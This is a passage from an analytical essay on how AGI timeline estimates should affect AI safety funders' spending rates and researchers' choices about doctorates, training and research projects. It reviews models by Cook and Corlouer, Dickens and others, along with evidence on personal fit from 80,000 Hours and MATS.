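Wentworth, Brundage and their critics argued about thresholds without calculating what anyone would gain from a better forecast. A few people have tried to calculate this, and nearly all of their models are about how fast a donor who wants to make AI safer should spend, given that nobody knows when AGI will arrive. A researcher faces a different choice, but these models do estimate how much a plan improves when the timeline estimate it is based on changes.

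### A funder with a single pot of money

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built the most detailed of these models. They imagine one funder who controls all the money that people worried about AI risk have set aside for reducing it. Each year, the funder spends some of the money and invests the rest. Spending can buy research, meaning whatever helps people make an AI system safe once they control it, or influence over the companies that build AGI. The model has five parts:

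1. The funder's capital *M* grows at a rate of return *r* and falls with spending on research (*x<sub>R</sub>*) and influence (*x<sub>I</sub>*):

$$\dot M = rM - x_R - x_I$$

2. Spending adds to a stock of research *R* and a stock of influence *I*. Both stocks also decay, since research goes out of date and a company that listens to the funder may lose its lead:

$$\dot R = x_R^{\eta_R} R^{\alpha_R} - \lambda_R R \qquad\qquad \dot I = c(t)\, x_I^{\eta_I} I^{\alpha_I} - \lambda_I I$$

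The exponents *η* are below 1, so returns diminish. The exponents *α* determine whether a larger stock makes further additions cheaper or more expensive, and *c*(*t*) falls over time as competition raises the cost of influence.

3. Research and influence combine into "preparedness" *S*, where *γ* is the relative importance of research and *ρ* determines how easily one can replace the other:

$$S = \left(\gamma R^{\rho} + (1-\gamma) I^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

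4. If AGI arrives at time *t*, the probability *Q*(*t*) that it goes well follows an S-shaped curve. Extra preparedness achieves little for a funder who is hopelessly unprepared or already well prepared, and most for one in between:

$$Q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-l(S - S_0)}}$$

5. The funder chooses the spending schedule with the highest utility *U*, where *p*(*t*) is the timeline and *d* is a discount of 2% a year for other disasters that would make the work pointless:

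$$U = \int_0^\infty p(t)\, Q(t)\, e^{-dt}\, dt$$

The last expression closely resembles the formula in the first section. The funder again averages over arrival dates, but uses *Q*(*t*) instead of the product of leverage and research progress.

The funder may also get a late warning, which Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm. The funder then learns exactly when AGI will arrive and can quickly spend part of the remaining money. A six-month warning that lets the funder spend 10% of the remaining money raises utility by 36%, and a one-year warning with 20% raises it by 56%. These two figures deserve little trust because a commenter who checked the equations found that the value of spending after the alarm wrongly depends on whether the user enters the money in dollars or in millions of dollars. The main results don't include the alarm.

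In the base case, the funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. Doubling a year's spending on research produces only 1.23 times as much new research, and the equivalent figure for influence is 1.15. Influence has a half-life of just under three years, compared with more than twenty for research.

The best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030 are then roughly those below, given as a share of the funder's capital per year. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success, respectively, if AGI had arrived in 2022. The success curve is flatter in the harder cases.

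| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that actual spending in 2022 was at most 3%.

The best spending rate depends heavily on the date, but the gain from getting it right is more modest. Compared with spending 4% every year, the best schedule raises utility by 12–39% if the median date is 2030, by 6–18% if it is 2040 and by 2–12% if it is 2050. The gain over spending exactly what the money earns is usually 5–15%. In the hard case with a 2030 median, which has the highest spending rate in the table, the best schedule beats the constant 4% by only 12%.

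The recommended rates also fall when the model includes uncertainty about its other inputs. In a later test, Cook drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges instead of fixing them at his best guesses. The best constant rate was then 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and about 6% afterwards.

These results depend on about forty inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes but "sometimes no more". The $4 billion in starting money assumes that donors would devote roughly 15% of a combined $32 billion to AI risk. More than half of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. In the model, halving the starting money lowers utility by 31%.

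The commenter who found the error in the fire alarm thought the general approach was sound for someone who controls the whole budget, but thought the mistakes made the exact results unreliable. Another problem is that the curve Cook and Corlouer fit to each timeline starts at zero, so it puts little probability on the next few years. This flaw was small in 2022, but it is serious for anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts.

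### What a funder gains by changing timelines

Two months later, Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the model to measure the value of a better timeline directly. He compared a short timeline, which had a median of 2027 and half its probability between 2025 and 2030, with a medium one. The medium timeline was the Metaculus community's forecast at the time, with a median of 2039 and half its probability between 2030 and 2060. A funder who gave each timeline 50% would have a combined median of 2030, the same as Kokotajlo's median from earlier in 2026. Ord's median of 2038 is close to that of the medium timeline.

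Suppose a funder has credence *p* in the short timeline and has planned the best schedule for it, *S<sub>p</sub>*. (*S* now stands for a schedule.) The funder then learns something and moves to a new credence *p*′. The gain from replanning is

$$U(S_{p'} \mid p') - U(S_p \mid p')$$

where the new credence determines the value of both schedules.

In his summary, Cook reports that a funder who moves from near certainty in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones, and replans, gains 40% in utility. The reverse move gains 20%. But his detailed results point the other way. These are the utilities for the medium level of difficulty:

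| | If the short timeline is right | If the medium timeline is right |
|---|---|---|
| Money: schedule for the short timeline | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Money: schedule for the medium timeline | 0.178 | 0.172 |
| Capacity: schedule for the short timeline | 0.134 | 0.148 |
| Capacity: schedule for the medium timeline | 0.113 | 0.217 |

In the two rows about money, a funder who wrongly believed in medium timelines goes from 0.178 to 0.213 after correcting the plan, a gain of 20%. One who wrongly believed in short timelines goes from 0.127 to 0.172, a gain of 35%. Cook also writes in his discussion that the largest gains go to people who are very confident in short timelines but mistaken. So the summary has probably swapped the two directions. Anyone who read only the summary would think that dismissing short timelines was the worse mistake, when in the model it is worse to spend too early and miss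 years of growth.

The gains are largest when alignment is hard and smallest when it is easy, probably because in the easy case the funder does well with almost any schedule.

The rows about capacity come from a second model, which Cook considers more applicable to individuals and teams. In it, a community has a stock of skills, people, knowledge and trust instead of money. The community can let this capacity grow, by 40% a year at first, or "crunch", which means using it up on work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date, such as applying safety ideas to current systems. Moving from medium to short timelines gains 18%, and moving from short to medium gains 45%. The 45% is larger than the 35% for money partly because a community that crunches too early gives up faster growth.

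The capacity model has the strange implication that the community crunches hardest after the single most likely date for AGI, because for a while after that date its capacity still grows faster than the probability of AGI's arrival declines. A commenter wondered whether this was a reason to reject the model. It is at least a reason to scrutinize the model's growth rate, because a team that cannot expect its abilities to grow by 40% a year has much less to gain from waiting.

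### Why small updates gain so little

According to Cook, a funder who changes their credence by less than 10 percentage points gains little or nothing by replanning, and even a move from 40% to 60% brings very little gain. A complete change of mind, by comparison, brings gains of 20% or 35%.

This is because a funder can adjust spending gradually, so a small change in credence calls for a small change in the schedule, and the old schedule is still nearly the best one. In problems like this, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. Moving from 40% to 60% is a fifth as large a change as moving from 0% to 100%, so it should gain about a twenty-fifth as much, or around 1%. This is only a rule of thumb, because in the spending model a small increase in credence can sometimes shift a lot of spending to earlier years.

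The large gains also go to people who have already changed their minds. Someone deciding whether to study timelines must average over everything they might learn, including that they were already right. A funder who is 90% confident in the medium timeline and could find out the truth has a 10% chance of gaining 0.035 and a 90% chance of gaining nothing, so they should expect to gain at most 0.0035, or 2% of their utility. An evenly split funder would gain more, but at most 10%, because they can already expect 0.175 by following the medium schedule and certainty would raise that to about 0.193. Real evidence provides much less than certainty, so actual gains would be smaller.

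Studying timelines also takes time away from other work. In an appendix, Cook considers someone who pauses work to think about timelines and then works more productively until AGI arrives. The pause is worthwhile if the extra output afterwards makes up for the output lost during it, so a 20% gain in productivity would justify a pause of up to a sixth of the time left, and a 2% gain about six weeks out of six years. People who learn they have more time than they thought benefit more, since they have more years to use the better plan. Cook calls the calculation "highly flawed", and it covers only thinking, not new research on timelines.

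The appendix also gives an example of how more thinking might change an uncertain person's estimate. Someone who starts at 0.6 might have a one-half chance of moving to 0.8, a one-quarter chance of staying at 0.6 and a one-quarter chance of falling to 0.2. (The average has to stay at 0.6, or they should have changed their estimate already.) Given the projects in the worked example, this person would start with project A and switch only if their estimate fell to 0.2. Switching would then raise the value of their choice from 4.8 to 6.6. A one-in-four chance of gaining 1.8 is worth 0.45, about a tenth of project A's original 4.4, even though the thinking would leave their choice unchanged three times out of four.

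Cook expected work on timelines to be most useful for people whose estimates could easily change, and for people who are highly confident in short timelines, particularly if they are giving up growth to act now. But he also thought the community was spending too little under either timeline. If so, most funders should have spent more whatever they believed about timelines. The largest possible gains from a better timeline estimate were about as large as the gain from correcting this underspending.

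### Why another model gives much lower rates

Michael Dickens calculated a far slower optimal spending rate in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021). In his model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. AGI is friendly if total research has passed some unknown threshold by the time it arrives, and otherwise everyone dies. With a median date around 2050, optimal spending peaks at 3% a year. With a median a century away, the funder spends nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. Even with a median ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% after that.

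The difference probably comes mainly from how the models value unspent money. In Dickens's 2021 model, a funder who survives the arrival of AGI can spend whatever remains on other good things, so safety research has a cost even if AGI is imminent. In Cook and Corlouer's model, leftover money is worthless. Dickens made the same assumption in an earlier draft, and the funder then spent a much larger share of its money each decade, sometimes all of it. Cook has since said he thinks money most likely won't be useful after superintelligence, which supports giving faster.

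Dickens has also returned to that assumption. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, asks how quickly he should give away his own donation fund if money stops mattering after the "singularity", and assumes that he wants to give equal amounts each year until then. If he knew it was five years away, he would give 20% of his starting wealth each year, and if he knew it was ten years away, 10%. If both are equally likely, he puts half the money into each plan, which means giving 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year. More generally, the share to give in year *t* is

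$$g(t) = \sum_{s \ge t} \frac{P(s)}{s}$$

where *P*(*s*) is the probability that the singularity comes in year *s*. With a median of seven years, this starts at about 20%. Uncertainty itself raises the early rate. Five and ten years average 7.5, and a donor who was sure of that date would give only about 13% a year.

| Model | Median date | Is leftover money worth anything after AGI? | Early spending per year |
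|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens, 2021 | 10 years away | Yes | 5% |
| Cook and Corlouer | 8 years away | No | 25–35% |
| Dickens, 2026 | 7 years away | No | About 20% of starting wealth |

Other assumptions probably contribute too. Cook and Corlouer's funder earns 20% a year at first, and they found that slower growth lowers the best rate of spending. Their funder can also buy influence, which fades quickly but eventually costs fifty times what it did in 2015, a reason to buy it early. Dickens's 2021 funder buys only research and can't speed up its spending within a decade.

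The newer model is the simplest of the three. Dickens assumes equal giving because early donations can have compounding effects while later ones benefit from better information, and he doesn't try to work out which matters more. He also leaves out investment returns. One reader objected that funds betting on AI might earn 50–100% a year, which would favour waiting. Dickens replied that he assumes about 5% after inflation, which hardly matters over so short a period, and that a few years of very high returns are no reason to expect more of them.

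Two donors with nearly identical timelines can therefore arrive at rates that differ by a factor of four or more because they disagree about whether money will matter after AGI. By comparison, moving the median from 2030 to 2040 in Cook and Corlouer's medium case lowers the rate from 30% to 12%.

### What drives the value of a safety career

People deciding on a career have built their own calculators. These typically multiply the probability of an AI catastrophe by the fraction of that risk one more researcher would remove and by the number of lives at stake.

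The AGI arrival date is an input to these models, but usually not the most important one. In a calculator that a university student published in 2026, a researcher's useful career ends when AGI arrives. Someone who graduates in 2029 has about three and a half working years if AGI arrives around the start of 2033, and about ten and a half if it arrives around the start of 2040. The later date roughly quadruples the graduate's total output, because the calculator counts experienced researchers as more productive.

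Other inputs vary much more. The student entered 0.75% as one forecasting group's probability of an AI catastrophe, then learned that the group's real estimate was 25%. The result is proportional to this number, so correcting it multiplies the value of the career by 33. The student was least confident about how much research helps, and assumed that every doubling of total effort removes 5% of the risk. The chance that humanity dies out from other causes also matters a lot, because it affects how many future people an AI catastrophe would prevent from existing.

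A similar calculator from 2022 used deliberately slow timelines, with a 10% chance of AGI within ten years and 50% within fifty. A career in AI safety still came out as extremely valuable unless someone was very confident in several pessimistic beliefs. One commenter noted that much of that value came from the enormous number of people who might live in the future.

The date can still matter for choosing research, because these calculators compare AI safety with something else, such as donating to global health charities. When both options are alignment projects, the number of future people cancels out because it multiplies the value of each by the same amount, and the overall probability of catastrophe largely cancels out too. Lead time still affects the comparison, because an early arrival date reduces the value of project B far more than that of project A. The comparison also depends on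 how much each kind of research reduces risk, which nobody has measured for AI safety as a whole, let alone for particular projects.

### From a funder's money to a researcher's time

Cook and Corlouer's main model includes money, research and influence but, as Cook has pointed out, not labour. Researchers can't save their time for later the way a funder can save money and earn interest on it. They can build skills instead of working on a project, but that takes years and improves only one person's abilities.

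When a reader asked Dickens whether his 2021 model could also describe labour, he tried treating recruitment and training as an investment that returned 20% a year. With a median AGI date of 2050, the best plan was to only build capacity until 2050 and then start direct research, even though there would be a 50% chance that AGI had already arrived. The plan looks good only because 20% annual growth for that long makes the field almost 200 times larger. Dickens wasn't sure he had modelled labour correctly, and this result suggests that a compound interest formula doesn't describe labour well.

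Projects are also harder to adjust than budgets, because a researcher usually has to keep a project or drop it, while a funder can spend slightly more next year. In the worked example, raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.4 didn't change which project was better, but a researcher who went from 0.4 to 0.6 could expect 16% more from switching to A than from staying with B. A funder who made the same update would gain roughly 1%. Even allowing for the time and effort of switching, a modest update can be worth much more to a researcher than to a funder if it crosses the break-even probability.

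For the same reason, a researcher may gain more than a funder from certainty about timelines. In the worked example at *p* = 0.5, certainty was worth a third of the expected value, compared with at most a tenth for Cook's evenly split funder, because projects A and B differ more than two ways of spending the same money do.

The funder's finding that false confidence in short timelines is the worse mistake doesn't apply as easily to researchers, because it depends on how fast money or capacity grows. In the worked example, both mistakes lead to a loss of 3. For a real researcher, which mistake is worse would depend on how much a quick project still helps if AGI comes late, and how much a slow one has produced if AGI comes early.

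The funder in Cook and Corlouer's model also controls the whole budget, so diminishing returns affect every decision. One researcher's choice of project is too small to change those returns much, but the researcher still has to consider what everyone else is doing. If most researchers react to alarming forecasts by moving to quick projects, the next person may do more good on a slow one, even if they share the others' timeline.

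No published model appears to use a researcher's timeline to compare particular alignment projects. The Global Priorities Project once proposed a model for prioritising between types of AI safety work. It planned to combine timeline distributions, expert judgement, and evidence on how well people in the past had predicted what would help with coming problems. The evidence on past predictions would be especially useful for judging foundational research, which helps only if researchers can anticipate what future systems will need.

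The model in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* has nearly the right structure for comparing research projects. It divides a budget between "fast" interventions, which do all their good in the first year, and "slow" ones, whose benefits arrive over a longer period, but it is meant for donors who focus on helping people in the near term. A newer calculation in Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* is about an individual, but it compares taking a master's degree with starting work straight away, rather than one research project with another. The better option depends on how heavily one weights the early years.

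The mathematics for comparing two projects is easy, as the worked example shows. But we lack data on how much of a typical project, in interpretability or agent theory for example, other people can use after two, five or ten years.

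## Should a researcher train first or start now?

Many people who want to work on alignment have to decide when to start before they have a project to choose. They can start now with the skills they have, or first build career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that raise a person's later impact. In *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, a master's student in Amsterdam described a typical case. The student had planned to do a four-to-five-year doctorate and then become a research scientist. Recent progress in AI had moved their estimate to a 50% chance of human-level AI within 15 years, and they were now considering engineering, which seemed to need much less preparation.

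A doctorate is a good test case because it takes long enough for the timeline estimate to matter, and because people who have finished or quit one disagree in detail about whether to do one.

### How much a doctorate depends on the date

Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, claimed that timelines change the value of a doctorate less than people suppose, and that personal fit changes it a great deal. Lawsen was an adviser at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, but he wrote in a personal capacity.

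Like Ord, he warned against treating a median as the date when AGI will arrive. He used a Metaculus forecast with a median of July 2027. Forecasters gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, six years from when he wrote, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. That leaves a 91% chance that a career started immediately could matter, and a 41% chance for one started six years later. If work done after AGI is worthless, the delayed career keeps 41/91, or 45%, of its value. Training that makes later work a little more than twice as good would offset the delay.

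Lawsen also thinks a doctorate is closer to an entry-level research job than to six more years of school, although the first year or two of an American doctorate may be mostly classes. Collin Burns, for example, was only in his second year when he published a paper that Lawsen singled out. Some careers also require a doctorate, so a person who skips it gets a different career rather than the same one six years sooner, and that career may be better or worse for reasons unrelated to AGI.

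The 45% is the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by the end of the delay. It equals the share of expected working time left only if we ignore retirement and assume that, until AGI arrives, its chance of arriving is the same every year. If AGI were certain to arrive in exactly ten years, five years of training would use up half the working time, even though AGI couldn't arrive during the training. If the yearly chance were constant and the median were ten years, there would be a 29% chance that AGI arrived during the training. The training would also use up about 29% of the expected working time, which is less than half because AGI might take 20 or 30 years.

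A simple formula includes the research a student does along the way. Let *s* be the share of working time left after the doctorate, and let *φ* be the value of a student's research compared with the work they would otherwise have done in those years. The doctorate breaks even if it makes later work *m* times as good, where

$$ms + \varphi(1-s) = 1 \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{1-\varphi(1-s)}{s}$$

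For a five-year doctorate and the same risk every year, this gives:

| Chance of AGI within five years | Required *m* if the student's research is worth nothing | Required *m* if it is worth half as much as other work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord) | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 50% (close to Kokotajlo's earlier forecast) | 2 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 |

The Amsterdam student is near the top row, since a 50% chance within 15 years implies about 21% within five. The bottom row applies to someone who finds the AI Futures Project's November forecasts convincing. The date matters a lot for that person, because few kinds of training would make their work three times as valuable as learning on the job would.

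Lawsen accepted that very short timelines weaken the case for a doctorate. They are probably correlated with AGI coming from scaled-up versions of today's best models, which are harder to study at a university than in a company. A student may also be unable to work on anything relevant to alignment, and a doctorate done purely to build skills looks worse if AGI is very close. Whatever the timeline, he thought it was a mistake for researchers to start a doctorate before checking whether they could go straight into the job.

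80,000 Hours' more recent advice puts more weight on speed. In a May 2026 summary of it, Qureshi describes three timelines, from a couple of years to a few decades, that have different implications for careers. He also describes a plan for moving into AI risk work within months.

### What the training is for

How much a doctorate helps depends on the job a person wants afterwards. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan recommend one mainly to people who want to become research leads, who generate and select research ideas and decide how to respond to results. They think these skills usually take around five years to learn, so a PhD looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years and much better if it is likely to be ten years away. Someone who wants to carry out other people's ideas will learn faster as a research engineer on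 a good team.

They argue that testing an idea can take six months, while an experienced mentor can often tell at once whether it is promising. A student who proposes an idea every week therefore learns to judge ideas far faster than someone who works alone and waits for results.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who quit a doctorate in Germany, reports nearly the opposite. Projects ran for months or years before anyone knew whether they had worked, and a busy supervisor might offer one meeting a week without being an expert in the student's topic. The former student also regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power, but considered this only a medium-sized problem because work on interpretability or new benchmarks can often use smaller models.

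Both accounts can be accurate because they describe different supervisors, and according to both, the mentor matters enormously. This supports Lawsen's view that a person should look closely at the particular doctorate on offer. Gleave and colleagues similarly think an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a doctorate at a low-ranked programme where nobody works on safety.

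Several readers thought that Gleave and colleagues underrated companies as places to train. They pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without doctorates, many of whom then get some research mentoring. One reader had joined OpenAI without any degree, after publishing papers largely unaided, but warned others not to generalize from such an unusual case.

Another reader objected that people who expect AGI *within* ten years often plan as if it were coming *in* ten years. Allowing for earlier dates doesn't always favour starting immediately, since a broad forecast also includes much later ones. Someone else replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every scenario. If a doctorate made a person's research three times as good, they would still achieve 50% more in half the research time.

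### Early work in a growing field

Lawsen's calculation assumes that a year of work is equally valuable whenever it happens. A commenter thought this seriously understated the urgency. The commenter estimated that the AI safety community was growing by 40% or more a year, and that if timelines were short it would still be growing by 10–20% or more when the danger arrived. By these estimates, doing a year of community-building one year earlier would make it 10–20% more valuable, and an extra year of labour now would be worth 3 to 10 times as much as an extra year a decade later.

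Growth of 10–20% a year compounds to a factor of only 2.6 to 6.2 over ten years, so the top of the commenter's range requires faster growth. According to a 2025 count of staff at AI safety organizations, the technical side had grown by about 21% a year since 2010, which compounds to a factor of 6.7 over ten years.

If work loses value as fast as the field grows, this growth affects the decision as much as the timeline does. For someone who sees a 50% chance of AGI within five years, field growth of 10% a year raises the required improvement from a factor of 2 to about 3.2, and growth of 20% raises it to about 5.

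That assumption is reasonable for recruitment, where people who join early can bring in others. For technical work, the commenter argued that some research has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year achieve far less than ten people working for ten years. How much this matters depends on whether the person starting now can do any of the steps that others are waiting for, and a beginner often can't.

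Lawsen agreed that a fuller model should include growth, but thought he had also left out factors that favour training. A doctorate mostly replaces a person's most junior years of work, which are usually their least productive. Research leads may become more valuable as newcomers who need direction join the field. Work done shortly before AGI can draw on a much better picture of what AGI will look like, and some work may stay useful after AGI as Metaculus defines it.

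Researchers can also change course later, but it is unclear whether this favours training first. Leaving a doctorate is easier than getting into one, so a student can start work if forecasts suddenly shorten. But if AGI arrives with little warning, the student will have no time to switch, whereas someone who started work early can still go back and train if timelines lengthen. Switching can be hard in either direction. Gleave and colleagues warn that moving from industry to a doctorate means a massive pay cut. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who had promised beforehand to reassess and did leave, but who knows students who should quit and don't, partly because quitting feels like failure.

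### Making a plan for each date

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* responds to people who become convinced that AGI is close and drop everything to work on it, often without the skills to contribute much. "Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value. The method has four steps:

1. Write down your credence that AGI arrives in 2027, in 2032 and in 2042.
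2. For each year, write the plan you would follow if you were certain of it.
3. Estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe in its own scenario.
4. Multiply each estimate by your credence in that scenario, and work towards the plan with the highest result.

The exercise makes people say what they would do in five years or in fifteen. But taken literally, it counts each plan's value only in the scenario it was made for, and a plan made for an early date may also be useful if AGI comes late. In the running example, project A is the plan for the short-timeline world and project B is the plan for the long one. The method compares 4*p* with 8(1 − *p*), so it favors B until *p* reaches 0.67, while the full calculation switches to A at 0.5. At *p* = 0.6, B scores higher under the method, by 3.2 to 2.4, because the method ignores the 5 that A would yield in the long-timeline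 world. The "~" in the title allows for this to some extent, since the post suggests that people who are averse to risk blend plans or choose one that is useful in all three scenarios. A commenter suggests a better version, which evaluates a whole policy, such as working on one strategy until 2027 and reconsidering if AGI hasn't arrived.

The method also depends on people's estimates of their own impact, and commenters thought these were too low for early dates. One had seen a few people make useful contributions within their first year, although most already had a background in machine learning. Another often heard aspiring researchers say they were doing a doctorate because they would have no impact if timelines were short. This commenter thought they drastically underestimated what they could do, particularly outside research, such as in governance and outreach.

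One reader instead asked how long to explore before committing, and used the standard rule of spending about 37% of the available time on exploration. With a median timeline of 15 years, that meant five to six years. But if the reader counted earlier work as a software engineer, only about three years of exploration remained, and if they also counted a computer science degree, less than one. The rule can't settle the question because its result depends so much on when a person starts counting.

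### When the slow path beats the sprint

A first-year university student put numbers on a similar choice, between sprinting into technical alignment research and staying at university to build foundations and perhaps help the field grow. The student estimated that sprinting would yield 5 units of impact if timelines are short and 2 if they are medium, while staying would yield none if timelines are short and 50 if they are medium. If short and medium timelines are equally likely, the expected impact is 3.5 units for sprinting and 25 for staying.

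If *p* is the probability of short timelines, the paths are equal when

$$5p + 2(1-p) = 50(1-p)$$

which gives *p* = 48/53, or about 91%. Even at 80% the slow path wins, by 10 to 4.4. The student concluded that being 91% confident about anything so uncertain ought to worry people.

The 91% comes almost entirely from the guess that the slow path is worth 50, which is ten times the most the sprint can achieve. The student invited readers to try other numbers, and modest changes bring the threshold down a long way:

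| Assumption | Sprint if short | Sprint if medium | Slow path if medium | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student's numbers | 5 | 2 | 50 | 91% |
| Beginners can do more in a hurry | 20 | 2 | 50 | 71% |
| A sprinter trains later if AGI hasn't come | 5 | 40 | 50 | 67% |
| Training is worth less | 5 | 2 | 10 | 62% |
| Beginners can do more and training is worth less | 20 | 2 | 10 | 29% |

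A researcher who starts now may still be able to train later. The student's version of the choice assumes that starting now uses up the time needed to build deep foundations, so the researcher never builds them. If they can build them a few years late, they keep most of the value of training first.

The thresholds range from 29% to 91%, so a better forecast of AGI won't help a researcher much until they have some idea of what they could achieve by training first and by starting now.

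### How much personal fit varies

80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* treats fit as a multiplier on how promising a career option is in general. Fit can matter as much as timelines only if that multiplier varies a lot, and there is some evidence on how much people's output differs.

*How much do people differ in productivity?* (80,000 Hours, 2021) summarizes Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review of research from several fields. In many ordinary jobs, the top 10% of people produce about a quarter of the output. In areas such as scientific citations and start-up profits, they account for between a third and almost all of the total. The summary concludes that in fields like scientific research, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make a person's expected output several times higher.

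That may be somewhat too strong for most research. The review found that log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, usually fit the data best. In such a distribution, the share produced by the top 10% determines how far apart the percentiles are:

| Share produced by the top 10% | Output at the 90th percentile compared with the 80th | Output at the 95th percentile compared with the 80th |
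|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| A third | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| Half | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |

Differences of this size are larger than the 1.25 needed to justify a doctorate on Ord's timeline and similar to the 2 needed on Kokotajlo's earlier one, but well short of the 5 needed when AGI is 80% likely within five years. Lawsen's conclusion therefore seems right for people with fairly long timelines and doubtful for those with very short ones.

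Differences in past output partly reflect luck, which a person choosing a career can't predict. Citations also exaggerate differences in ability, since researchers tend to cite papers that are already well known. Even so, 80,000 Hours found the clearest evidence of predictable performance in science. Scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, predict later publications, and early-career performance predicts lifetime publications even after allowing for luck.

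The best data on alignment itself come from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with AI safety mentors. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026), an unsigned analysis of its selection process, compared fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings. The application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. The written summary gives the figure as less than 25%, which contradicts the last two figures. Each cohort had fewer than 70 fellows with complete data, so the percentages are imprecise. In its wider review, MATS (2026) found that a coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did.

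Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that outcomes were even less predictable in programmes that combine a medical degree with a doctorate. No measure from students' applications predicted their performance on the programme or their later research effort, even in a comparison of the top and bottom fifths.

Both results cover only people who had already passed selection. Among all applicants, the same measures might predict much more. The MATS ratings are also a poor guide to how much fellows' output varied, because they average over 7 on a scale of about 1 to 10, so no fellow could score three times the average. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* calls it plausible that the top one to five scholars in a cohort produce most of its impact, but presents this as a guess to investigate.

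Fit should count for less when it is hard to predict. Suppose the top 10% of researchers produce half the output, but a person can predict only 30% of the variance in log output. Someone whose predicted fit is at the 95th percentile should then expect about 1.8 times the output of someone at the 80th. With perfect prediction, the ratio would be 2.8.

Alumni outcomes are weaker evidence about fit. According to MATS, 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, but many might have done so without the fellowship. Of the 123 alumni who answered a 2025 MATS survey, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé and 24 with giving them professional connections. This suggests people can build some career capital in 12 weeks, though engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

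### One person and two projects

All these studies compare different people doing similar work, but a researcher choosing a project needs to know how well they would do at two different kinds of work. If they are three times as productive as their colleagues at everything, both projects become three times as valuable and the choice between them stays the same.

Only the ratio of the researcher's fit for the two projects matters. In the worked example, doubling a researcher's relative fit for foundational work raised the break-even probability from 0.5 to 0.85. A 20% advantage raises it to 0.62, which is enough to keep project B ahead when the researcher's estimate of *p* moves from 0.4 to 0.6.

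We don't know whether alignment researchers typically have a 20% or a 200% advantage in one kind of work. MATS found that mentors' ratings of domain skill, research execution, safety knowledge and commitment mostly rise and fall together. This could mean that good researchers are good at everything, in which case fit matters less for choosing a project than the differences between researchers suggest. It could also mean that mentors form one overall impression and score everything to match. The same review found that interpretability mentors put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skill when ranking applicants, while control and oversight mentors valued software engineering and soft skills. These preferences don't show which researchers do well in each area.

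The student who compared the sprint with the slow path doubts that fit should count for so much, because people can learn most things if they try hard. Even if that is true over a long career, a person who expects AGI in three years has little time to learn, so how well a project fits their current skills can matter more.

People can also learn about their own fit fairly quickly. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* recommends starting with a few hours of reading, then talking to people in the field, then doing a project of one to four weeks before committing to an internship or graduate study. In the worked example at *p* = 0.5, both projects are worth 4.5. Suppose the researcher is equally likely to be 50% better or 50% worse than assumed at foundational work (project B), and a month-long trial gives the right answer three times out of four. They would choose B after a good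 trial and expect 5.6, or choose A after a bad one and expect 4.5. The average gain is about 0.56, and spending a month on the trial would lose less than 0.1 if value builds up evenly over five years. By comparison, research on timelines that moved *p* to 0.4 or 0.6 would gain 0.3.

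## Should a researcher plan for the likeliest date or for the dates where work counts most?

The calculations for projects A and B have so far assumed that good research helps equally no matter when AGI arrives. If it helps more at some dates than others, two researchers with the same timeline estimate can reasonably choose different projects.

Take a researcher with *p* = 0.4, for whom B was ahead by 5.2 to 4.6. Now suppose that leverage is twice as high in the short-timeline world, perhaps because few other people will have had time to contribute. The values in that world double:

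$$V_A = 2(0.4 \times 4) + 0.6 \times 5 = 6.2$$

$$V_B = 2(0.4 \times 1) + 0.6 \times 8 = 5.6$$

Project A is now better. The researcher can reach the same answer by keeping the original values and replacing *p* with an effective probability

$$p^* = \frac{kp}{kp + (1-p)}$$

where *k* is leverage in the short-timeline world divided by leverage in the long one. With *k* = 2, *p*\* is 0.8/1.4, or 0.57, which is above the break-even point of 0.5. It is only a weight for planning. The researcher still thinks AGI will probably take more than five years.

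For these two projects, A is the better choice when *k* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. At *p* = 0.4, this means work has to count more than 1.5 times as much in the short-timeline world as in the long-timeline world. On Ord's timeline, where *p* is 0.2, it has to count more than four times as much. At *p* = 0.6, A is better unless work in the short-timeline world counts less than two-thirds as much.

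### Deriving leverage from the chance of catastrophe

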